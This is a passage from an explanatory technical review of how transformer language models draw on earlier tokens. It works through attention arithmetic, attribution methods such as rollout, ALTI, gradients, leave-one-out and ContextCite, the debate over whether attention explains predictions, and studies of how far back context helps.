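# Which earlier tokens language models use as context, by distance, syntax and meaning

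## How does a transformer read earlier words?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The best-known large ones, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's central component, attention, connects each word directly to every earlier word in the text, but the earlier words contribute very unequally. At the last word of a long paragraph, a model may draw heavily on one noun from three sentences back and hardly at all on most of the words in between.

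Distance, grammar and meaning could all plausibly affect how much a transformer draws on each earlier word, and they can point to different words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. In a sentence about someone who walks along a pond and notices trees "along the bank", the word "pond" shows that "bank" doesn't mean the financial kind. Both examples come from the chapter on transformers in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Measuring how much each factor matters in an actual model takes experiments, which are hard to understand without knowing how a transformer works.

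### Tokens and the causal mask

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones may be split, sometimes depending on whether a space comes before them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) mentions that "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Apart from any marking of position, this first vector is the same wherever the token occurs. "Bank" therefore starts with the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, and anything specific to a particular use has to come from the context, the tokens that precede it.

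A language model is trained to predict the next token. At every position in a real text, it computes a probability for each token that might follow, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Because the model processes all positions at once, it could copy the answer from the next position in the input if nothing prevented it. The causal mask prevents this by setting the attention score to minus infinity wherever a later token would contribute to an earlier one. This makes the attention weight exactly zero, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

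In a left-to-right transformer, later words don't change the vectors of earlier ones. Take the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", from Jurafsky and Martin. It might continue "was too tired" (the chicken) or "was too wide" (the road). At "it", either noun could be the referent, so a useful vector there should include information about both. If the sentence continues "was too wide", the vector at "it" stays the same, and the model can represent that "it" means the road only at "wide" or later.

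Some transformers have no such mask. A newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) distinguishes decoders, which generate text from left to right, from encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The original translation system had both, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Developers usually train an encoder by hiding words and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. At "it", BERT does have access to "wide". The difference matters for reading older research, because a result about BERT may involve attention to later words, which a decoder cannot have. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier surveys of how these models work internally dealt mainly with encoders.

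### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is a component that weights the available tokens at each token and copies in a mixture of information from them. One example is a single head in a decoder at the last word of "The river rose until the bank", with each word treated as one token.

The head begins by multiplying each token's current vector, x, by three matrices that training has fixed. This yields three new vectors per token. The query at "bank" encodes what sort of token would be relevant there. The key at "river" encodes what "river" offers for matching. The value at "river" holds the material that "river" will pass on if the head draws on it. With i for the current token and j for any token up to and including i:

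qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

Then the head compares the query with each key. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (the dot product), and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

In an example where d is 4, the query at "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key at "river" is (1, 1, 0, 1). The products of their matching entries add up to 4, and dividing by the square root of d, which is 2, gives "river" a score of 2. With the key (0, 1, 1, 0), "rose" scores 1, and with (0, 0, 1, 0), the second "the" scores 0. The example leaves out the other tokens, including "bank" itself, to keep the arithmetic short.

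A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₘ), with the sum running over every token m from the first to i

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| rose | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the (second) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

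Finally, the head adds up the values in these proportions. Suppose each value has two entries, one for water and one for upward movement, with "river" at (1, 0), "rose" at (0, 1) and "the" at (0, 0). The head's output at "bank" is then (0.67, 0.24). In real models, the entries rarely have such clear meanings. Another matrix, W_O, converts the output to the length of the model's main vectors so that the model can add it to the vector at "bank".

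Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d controls how sharply the head selects. Without it, the three scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and "river" would receive 0.87 of the attention. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries produce more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make softmax's gradients too small for training to work well. Their heads used vectors with 64 entries, so they divided the scores by 8.

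Since the weights sum to one, a head can give "river" more weight only by giving other tokens less. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that finite scores give every available token a weight above zero, so a head never excludes an earlier token completely. In a long text, these small weights add up. Adding 1,000 tokens before the example, each with a score of 0, lowers the weight on "river" from 0.67 to about 0.007. Restoring the original weight would require a score of about 7.6 instead of 2.

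The attention formula does not include distance. With the same query and key, "river" scores 2 whether it is four words back or four thousand, unless a positional encoding, which supplies information about token positions, changes the score. In the recurrent networks that came before transformers, a signal from an early word had to pass through every step in between, but attention covers any distance in one step. So if transformers favour nearby words, that preference must come from the positional encoding and from what the model learns in training.

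### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A single head produces a single weighted average, and an average blurs its ingredients. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads side by side, each with its own matrices. At "bank", one head might draw on "river" while another draws on "the", a sign that a noun is due. (Whether real heads divide the work so neatly is another matter.)

Each layer has a set of parallel attention heads and a feedforward network that processes each position's vector separately. Only the attention heads bring in information from other positions. Jurafsky and Martin report that the smallest version of GPT-3 has 12 layers and the largest has 96.

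The residual stream, a running vector at each token position, connects the layers. Every component reads from it and adds its result back. The stream at "bank" begins as the standard vector for that token. A head adds some information from "river", a feedforward network adds a result computed from the combination, and later layers continue in the same way. The model computes its prediction from the final vector, so by the top layer the stream usually represents the next token more than the current one. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different parts of the stream without interfering with one another.

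The same paper divides the work of an attention head between two circuits. The QK circuit, made up of the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, made up of the value and output matrices W_V and W_O, determines what the head copies from those tokens. Algebraically, the matrices in each circuit act only as a pair. For a given attention weight, a token contributes the same information regardless of which later token attends to it.

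Elhage and colleagues found that this split causes errors in models with one layer of attention and no feedforward networks. Suppose one head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more probable whenever the head draws on "keep". The OV circuit receives no information about whether "in" or "at" made the link, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often saw errors of this type. The split also means that a list of the tokens a head attends to doesn't show what the head took from them.

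### Indirect routes

In a model with several layers, information from one word can reach another through a third. Suppose a head at "rose" draws on "river" in the first layer, so that the stream at "rose" now holds something about rivers. In the second layer, a head at "bank" draws on "rose" and may pick up that information without drawing on "river" directly. Because the causal mask lets information move only forward through the text, the intermediate word must stand between the other two.

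Looking only at the second head can make "river" seem much less important than it is, as some invented weights show. Suppose the first head, at "rose", gives "river" a weight of 0.8, and the second head, at "bank", gives "rose" 0.5 and "river" only 0.05. Multiplying the weights along the path through "rose" gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, eight times the direct weight. This is a rough estimate, since the second head may copy a part of the stream at "rose" that has nothing to do with rivers, and feedforward networks alter the stream along the way.

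The number of possible routes grows quickly as layers and heads are added. For a simplified model with two layers of one head each, Ferrando and colleagues list four routes: through both heads, through only the first, through only the second, and past both. In any attention-only model, a route either skips a given layer or goes through one of its heads, so L layers of H heads give (1 + H)^L routes. A model with six layers of eight heads has 531,441 routes.

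Elhage and colleagues call two heads chained in this way a "virtual attention head". Such chains mattered little in their small two-layer models. These models were more powerful than one-layer ones because the first layer's output changed the queries and keys of the second, and so changed where the second layer's heads attended. An earlier word can also have an indirect effect this way. For example, "river" can alter the key at "rose" and so cause a head at "bank" to attend to "rose". Results from two-layer models don't show how much each effect matters in a model with dozens of layers, which has far more room for both.

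A low attention weight on a word does not prove that the model didn't use it. Researchers also dispute, for other reasons, how much attention weights reveal. A safer approach is to change the context and see how the model's predictions change, which requires a measure of how good a prediction is.

### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and halving the probability adds 0.69 nats.

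Suppose the example continues with "gave way" and a full stop, and the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. The losses are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39 nats, which average 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which is 4 here. This means the model did as well on these tokens, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options. Lower loss and lower perplexity both indicate better predictions.

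If deleting "The river rose until" lowers the probability of "gave" from 0.125 to 0.0625, the loss on that token rises by 0.69 nats. This rise measures how much the deleted words contributed to the prediction. Differences averaged over long texts tend to be much smaller. For example, a rise of 0.1 nats in the average loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.105.

Jurafsky and Martin stress that perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and figures from models with different vocabularies are hard to compare. Comparing the same model's perplexity on the same tokens, with and without part of the context, avoids this problem.

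## How can we tell which earlier tokens a model used?

One way to tell whether a model used an earlier token is to remove, alter or hide it and measure the change in the output. This change is the token's influence. For example, we can delete "river" from "The river rose until the bank" and see how the loss on the next word changes. But each deletion requires another run of the model, and the resulting text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Many researchers instead use numbers the model already computes, and these often don't match the results of deletion.

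### Attention weights

A model computes attention weights as it runs, so a researcher only has to store them, usually as an average over the heads of a layer or over the whole model. Each head's weights show exactly how it divided its attention, but not what information it took from each token or whether later layers used the result.

An experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how little attention weights can reveal about which tokens a model used. A model was instructed not to use a certain word, and sometimes used it anyway. If it failed because it overlooked the instruction, attention to "Do not" should have been lower in the failures. Among the cases where most failures occurred, that attention averaged 0.006 in both failures and successes. Attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. A difference confined to a few heads could have disappeared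 in these averages, but the averages could not have been used to predict whether the model would use the forbidden word. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of information use.

### Weights scaled by value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes next to nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the product. If f(xⱼ) is the vector of token j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it, the contribution of token j to token i is:

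‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose a head at "bank" gives most of its attention to the opening "The", whose transformed vector is (0.03, 0.04). The transformed vectors for "river" and "rose" are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The example again leaves out the other tokens.

| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5% |
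| river | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 71% |
| rose | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 24% |

The head's output is about (0.62, 0.23). If the vector for "The" were zero, the output would be (0.60, 0.20). So "The" supplies about 5% of the content, even though it gets 80% of the attention.

Deleting "The" from the text would have a much larger effect. The remaining weights would have to sum to one, so "river" would get 0.75 and "rose" 0.25, and the output would become (3, 1), nearly five times as long. "The" passes on almost no information, but the attention it takes keeps the head's output small. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. So even in a single head, a token's influence can be very different from its contribution.

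Using 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gave large weights to commas, full stops and the special separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but that these tokens contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, on a scale where −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and weight was only 0.06, so the weights alone would not have shown that BERT discounts common words.

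Vector length does not account for direction. A long vector may have no effect on the next word, and two long vectors may cancel out if they point in opposite directions. The measure also covers only one layer at a time.

### Tracing attention through the layers

By the higher layers, the vector at "rose" contains material from other tokens, so attention to "rose" is no longer attention to that word alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to recover the original tokens with a method called attention rollout. It multiplies the weights along every route through the layers and adds up the routes. To allow for the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward, it first averages each layer's matrix of attention weights, A, with the identity matrix, I:

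Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the top layer to the bottom gives each input token's estimated share in each final vector. In the previous section's invented example, the weight from "rose" to "river" was 0.8 in the first layer, and the weight from "bank" to "rose" was 0.5 in the second. Halving these weights gives 0.4 and 0.25, and multiplying the results gives 0.10 for the route through "rose". The direct link from "bank" to "river" in the second layer had a weight of 0.05, so it counts for at most 0.025 after halving.

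To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. Raw attention agreed fairly well with these changes in the first layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation was −0.11 in the third layer and 0.29 in the last. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. A variant called attention flow, which treats each weight as a pipe's capacity and computes how much could pass through the network, reached 0.70.

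That improvement is large, but it is on one narrow task. In a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, neither method's correlation with gradients (another measure of importance, described below) was above 0.14. Both methods also ignore the lengths of value vectors and everything the feedforward networks do.

Rollout has a further problem in decoders, which have a causal mask, unlike Abnar and Zuidema's model. The mask lets every position attend to the first token but only the last position attend to the last token, so rollout favours early tokens unless the researcher corrects for it. A researcher studying distance could easily mistake this bias for a real effect.

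*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduces ALTI, a refinement of attention rollout. ALTI still multiplies across layers, but it replaces the raw attention weights with estimates of each token's contribution. The closer a token's weighted vector is to the combined output of attention, the larger its estimated contribution.

### Splitting the prediction into contributions

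None of these methods measures how an earlier token affects the model's prediction. A token could supply much of the final vector without making the next word any more likely. To measure this effect, researchers use logits, the raw scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, showed how to split the logits exactly into one part per context token, plus a remainder from the model's constant terms:

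zᵢ = Σ z′ᵢₖ + bᵢ, with the sum running over every token k from the first to i

Oh and Schuler's method carries a separate vector for each source token through the whole network. Attention is easy to split up this way, because once the attention weights are known, a head only takes weighted sums. Feedforward networks are nonlinear, so the method replaces the curve with its tangent at the given input, where both give the same output. Subtracting one token's part and applying softmax gives a new probability for the next word. The drop in log probability, called ΔLP, measures the token's importance. The logarithms are base 2, so ΔLP is 1 if the probability halves. The whole calculation takes one run of the model.

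Across about 190 million pairs of tokens in the smallest model in Meta's open OPT family, which has 125 million parameters, ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and with gradients. The correlation with attention was strongest in the first layer, as in Abnar and Zuidema's results.

The sum is exact, but the method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it gives "river" no credit for changing where later heads attend. Deleting "river" would show this effect. ΔLP is therefore best understood as the content a token supplied, given where the heads attended.

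Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) combined logits with ALTI in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Their method, ALTI-Logit, first finds how much the stream at each position adds to a word's logit, then divides that amount among the input tokens mixed into the stream. In their illustration, two streams add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first stream and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

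Comparing two candidate words helps to separate grammar from topic. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. ALTI-Logit traced the difference mainly to "report", the word that makes the verb singular. Deletion and two gradient methods pointed to other words and disagreed with each other. Across several sets of grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the mixing step ranked the decisive word higher than deletion or gradients did.

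This comparison assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the correct answer under the rules of grammar. If GPT-2 used some other cue, a method that correctly identified that cue would score badly. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two test sets because, in sentences such as "Many people have", either "many" or "people" could determine the verb form. But nobody can remove every unexpected cue, so agreement with grammar is only indirect evidence that a method correctly identifies the words the model used.

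### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if a token's initial vector changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all tokens. Researchers use the length of a token's gradient to measure the model's sensitivity to that token, or multiply the gradient by the token's vector to estimate the token's contribution. Unlike ΔLP, an ordinary gradient includes changes in where heads attend.

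But gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a large change. Gradients also shrink when the model is confident. A small rise in the next token's logit raises its log probability by half as much if the token's probability is 0.5, and by only a hundredth as much if it is 0.99. The gradients of all context tokens shrink too, including that of the word that made the model confident. Oh and Schuler warn that this understates the importance of context for words that a model predicts well.

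One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at many points between a neutral input and the real one. But the 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues cites a proof that integrated gradients and SHAP, a method from game theory, can be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave if its input changed.

### Deleting, replacing and masking

Removing a token and running the model again shows whether the prediction would have been different without it. Leave-one-out repeats this test for each token in turn. Because it needs no assumptions about what happens inside the model, many of the studies above use some form of it as their standard.

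Removing a token can still give a misleading result, because it can also change how the remaining words read. Without "river", the example becomes "The rose until the bank", where "rose" looks like a flower. The change in the prediction then comes partly from losing "river" and partly from the damage to "rose". The primer explains that ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the input, creates unrealistic text on which models may behave oddly. One solution is to retrain the model on the altered text, but this takes a lot of computation and changes the model under study.

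Replacing "river" with "market" keeps the sentence grammatical, but it measures the contrast between the two words rather than the effect of having no word there. Researchers can instead mask "river", which leaves the text unchanged but prevents attention heads from attending to it. If they mask it only in the higher layers, "rose" may already have picked up information from "river" in the lower layers and can still pass it on.

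Leave-one-out tests, which remove one token at a time, can underrate repeated tokens. If "river" occurs twice and the prediction depends on having at least one occurrence, the test may rate both as unimportant because removing either one leaves the other in place.

### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

In a long prompt, people usually want to know which sentence or document an answer came from, a task called context attribution. Leave-one-out needs a separate run for each sentence or document. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a method that needs fewer runs. It deletes a random half or so of the sentences, runs the model, and records how probable the original answer still is. After a number of these runs, it fits a linear model that predicts the log odds of the original answer from which sentences were present. Each sentence's score is its weight in the linear model.

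The method fits the weights with Lasso regression, which sets most of them to zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. It also lets the method use fewer runs than there are sentences; in one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Random deletions also help when the context repeats information. Suppose either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, and score the output as 1 when the answer survives and 0 when it doesn't. Leave-one-out gives both sentences 0. With random deletions, the answer always survives when the first sentence is present and survives half the time when it is absent, so an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. The fit also has a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 when both sentences are present, although the actual score is 1. A linear model can divide credit between the sentences,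 but it can't represent the fact that either one is enough.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by reusing stored computations, working through the context hierarchically, and using a smaller model as a stand-in. The smaller the stand-in, the less its scores matched those of the real model. AT2, a 2025 successor to ContextCite, uses deletion results to learn how much each attention head should count, and afterwards needs only attention. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) examines theoretically how many runs it takes to approximate all the leave-one-out values at once, assuming that the model is stable in a certain sense.

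All these methods make a single pass over the context, so they can miss the original source of an answer when the context includes the model's own earlier writing. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) give the example of an airline assistant that promises a full insurance refund. The assistant bases this promise on its own earlier message judging the customer eligible, which it based on the health reason the customer gave. A single pass gave the highest score to a nearby cancellation notice that didn't mention insurance. Tang and colleagues traced the answer to earlier turns, then traced each of those turns in the same way. With four open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

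Language models wrote the reference answers for that test, and the researchers checked a sample. In many of the conversations, a different model had written the assistant's replies. The test therefore shows whether a method can find where information came from, but is weaker evidence about what the model that wrote the reply used. Still, plain averages of attention weights did about as well as ContextCite once both followed the chain backwards, so attention weights can be good for finding sources even where they measure influence poorly.

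### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued over this distinction in 2019, mostly using models that were not transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks (LSTMs) that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer averaged the resulting vectors, and a classifier used the average to judge, for example, whether a film review was positive.

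Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out. The average rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.3 on film reviews from IMDb, and between 0.05 and 0.14 on one set of newsgroup posts. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processed each word separately, attention matched the gradients far more closely; on IMDb, the correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This suggests that attention matched the gradients poorly in the LSTM largely because the vector at each word already contains information from neighbouring words, as it does in the higher layers of a transformer.

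Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that attention alone doesn't justify naming "waste" as the reason for the prediction. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from medical notes. Changing its weights did change its positive diagnoses, probably because they depended on a few telling words.

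Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the new weights had to preserve only one number, the model's output, so it is unsurprising that some other combination works. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

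They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two news datasets, accuracy (measured by F1, where 1 is perfect) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Since these models hardly needed attention, altering it could show very little, and Wiegreffe and Pinter set them aside.
- They trained eight copies of the same model from different random starting points. For some kinds of text the weights varied considerably between copies, so part of the difference that Jain and Wallace had found was ordinary variation.
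- They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the weights couldn't move as far as when Jain and Wallace adjusted them text by text.
- They gave fixed weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its neighbours, to see whether the weights would help it.

The last test produced these F1 scores:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights the simple network learned | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the imitator |
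|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

On every dataset, the simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The imitator's weights usually did worse, except on the anaemia dataset, where they had stayed closer to the LSTM's. So training does put information about important words into attention weights. But this doesn't prove that those weights caused the LSTM's own predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their imitators are a reason for caution when looking for one true explanation in the weights.

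Their disagreement is largely about what an explanation is. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one correctly describes how the model reached its output. Jain and Wallace's results are evidence against assuming that attention weights are faithful without further tests. The results don't show that the weights are arbitrary, or that attention doesn't affect the model's output.

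### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, brought the argument to models that predict the next word. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, with passages from English Wikipedia cut to 512 tokens. Their first step was to average attention by distance over all heads and layers:

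| Distance in tokens | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0061 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |
| Fall from 5 to 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Attention fell steeply over the first 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off. Dangal and Shakya note that part of the fall may be arithmetic, because the attention weights must sum to one however many tokens there are. They suspect that function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation) collect information from nearby words and make it available to later ones.

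Replacing these words with line breaks gave mixed support. In OPT, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. In GPT-2 this was true at 7 of 20 distances, and in the smaller Llama at none. Repeated runs with the same settings also gave estimates that differed by as much as a factor of two.

Next, they added commas. A comma went between any two neighbouring content words, as a rough stand-in for the boundary between clauses. For comparison, they inserted the same number of random content words at random places. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 and the random words lowered it by 0.029. So the commas did less harm than random words, which is not the same as helping. In the larger Llama, commas at a distance of 50 moved the target up by 3,294 places in the model's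 ranking of possible next words, against 280 for the random words. (Its vocabulary has about 128,000 entries.)

Commas placed every 10 or 20 tokens generally worked less well, which Dangal and Shakya take as a sign that position in the sentence matters. But this rule could also put a comma where no clause ends, turning "heavy rain" into "heavy, rain". The random words were also put in different places from the commas, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of a comma from the effect of its position.

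In their main experiment, Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount, up to 2, to the attention score of every function word in every head. At the highest setting, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama. If function words work as relays and attention is what limits them, predictions should have improved.

GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse from 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 points. However, the results for both Llama models come from only two random seeds (repetitions with different random choices), while the comma test had four or five.

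The size of the shift is puzzling. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, which in a single head would raise attention to function words by only about a fifth if they already held about four fifths of the total. Dangal and Shakya also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens. Many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the bias may have changed less.

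In a final test, the models had to recall which of four invented names belonged to a given fact. Dangal and Shakya conclude that how quickly attention falls with distance doesn't predict success, but their comparison between models doesn't support this. Attention fell least in OPT, which did best at a distance of 80 tokens (84% correct), and most in GPT-2, which did worst (10%). The smaller Llama was between them in both attention and success (58.5%). The results within each model are better evidence. OPT's success rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its average attention fell by 70%. However, the spacing between the competing facts also changed with the distance.

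Dangal and Shakya infer that function words contribute through what their vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. That goes too far, since information can move from one token's position to another only through attention. The models may have learned suitable attention weights in training, so extra attention would not help even if the existing attention were essential. Lowering attention to function words would have tested that possibility more directly. Averaging over all heads and biasing them all equally could also hide a few heads that depend on function words. The experiment still gives good reason not to treat average attention as a measure of importance, at least in these small models, because raising it did not reliably improve their predictions.

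## How far back does context still help?

Researchers can measure how far back context helps by giving a model only the last n tokens and increasing n until its predictions stop improving. In 2018, predictions stopped improving at about 200 tokens. In recent models, the average loss keeps falling as n grows into the thousands, although most of the predictions researchers have tested individually need fewer than a hundred tokens.

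### From 200 tokens to thousands

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how far back LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, use context. They trained some on Wall Street Journal articles (0.9 million tokens) and others on Wikipedia (2.1 million), then found the shortest context that brought perplexity within about 1% of its value with all the earlier text. This was about 150 tokens for the news articles and about 250 for Wikipedia. Larger networks and different training settings changed how well the LSTMs predicted, but not how far back they used context.

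Individual words differed widely from these averages. To predict a determiner such as "the", the LSTMs used only about the last 10 tokens. Text more than 50 tokens back barely helped them predict common words, but text more than 200 tokens back still helped with rare words. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 tokens barely changed the loss, but replacing it with unrelated text raised the loss. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs retained only the rough topic of distant text.

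Recurrent networks lack a transformer's direct access to distant words, so their short reach is unsurprising. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested transformers built for long documents. Their main model, the Routing Transformer, has 490 million parameters and accepts about 8,000 tokens. On old books from Project Gutenberg, its perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context.

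Some tokens did benefit from earlier text. When the next token had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back, perplexity kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. For fiction and other continuous books, it fell until the context reached about 5,000 tokens. In one novel, the model used the heading "Chapter IV" to predict "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens later. Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the new numeral by more than 10 nats, cutting its probability by a factor of over 20,000. But the model could not use an exact copy of the coming passage once the copy was more than 2,000 tokens away.

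The Routing Transformer's design may explain part of this. To save computation, 20 of its 22 layers could attend only to nearby tokens, leaving only two that could bring in information from farther back.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the loss of ordinary transformers on web text kept falling as context grew, out to at least 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. They measured the loss at each position in 30,000 stretches of text, each 4,096 tokens long, with models that included OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B. The loss also kept falling on Wikipedia, but on poetry it seemed to level off.

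This method compares different tokens, because tokens with more context also come later in the text. If web pages tend to end with lists or standard notices, later tokens would be easier to predict whatever the context. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also counted pairs of characters without using a model. In the web text, characters thousands of places apart were still slightly correlated, so distant text contained some information that a model could use. Still, 4,096 tokens is only about 3% of the context that Llama 3.2 accepts. A falling average loss also doesn't guarantee that a model can find a particular fact, and models often miss facts in the middle of a long text.

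### Why more training text extends the reach

The amount of training text may explain part of the difference between old and new models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that tokens far apart are only weakly correlated. They assume that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β, where β depends on the text. In a training text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if the real correlation is larger than that, so its usable distance, n*, grows with the amount of text:

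n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If β were 1, for example, doubling the usable distance would take four times as much text.

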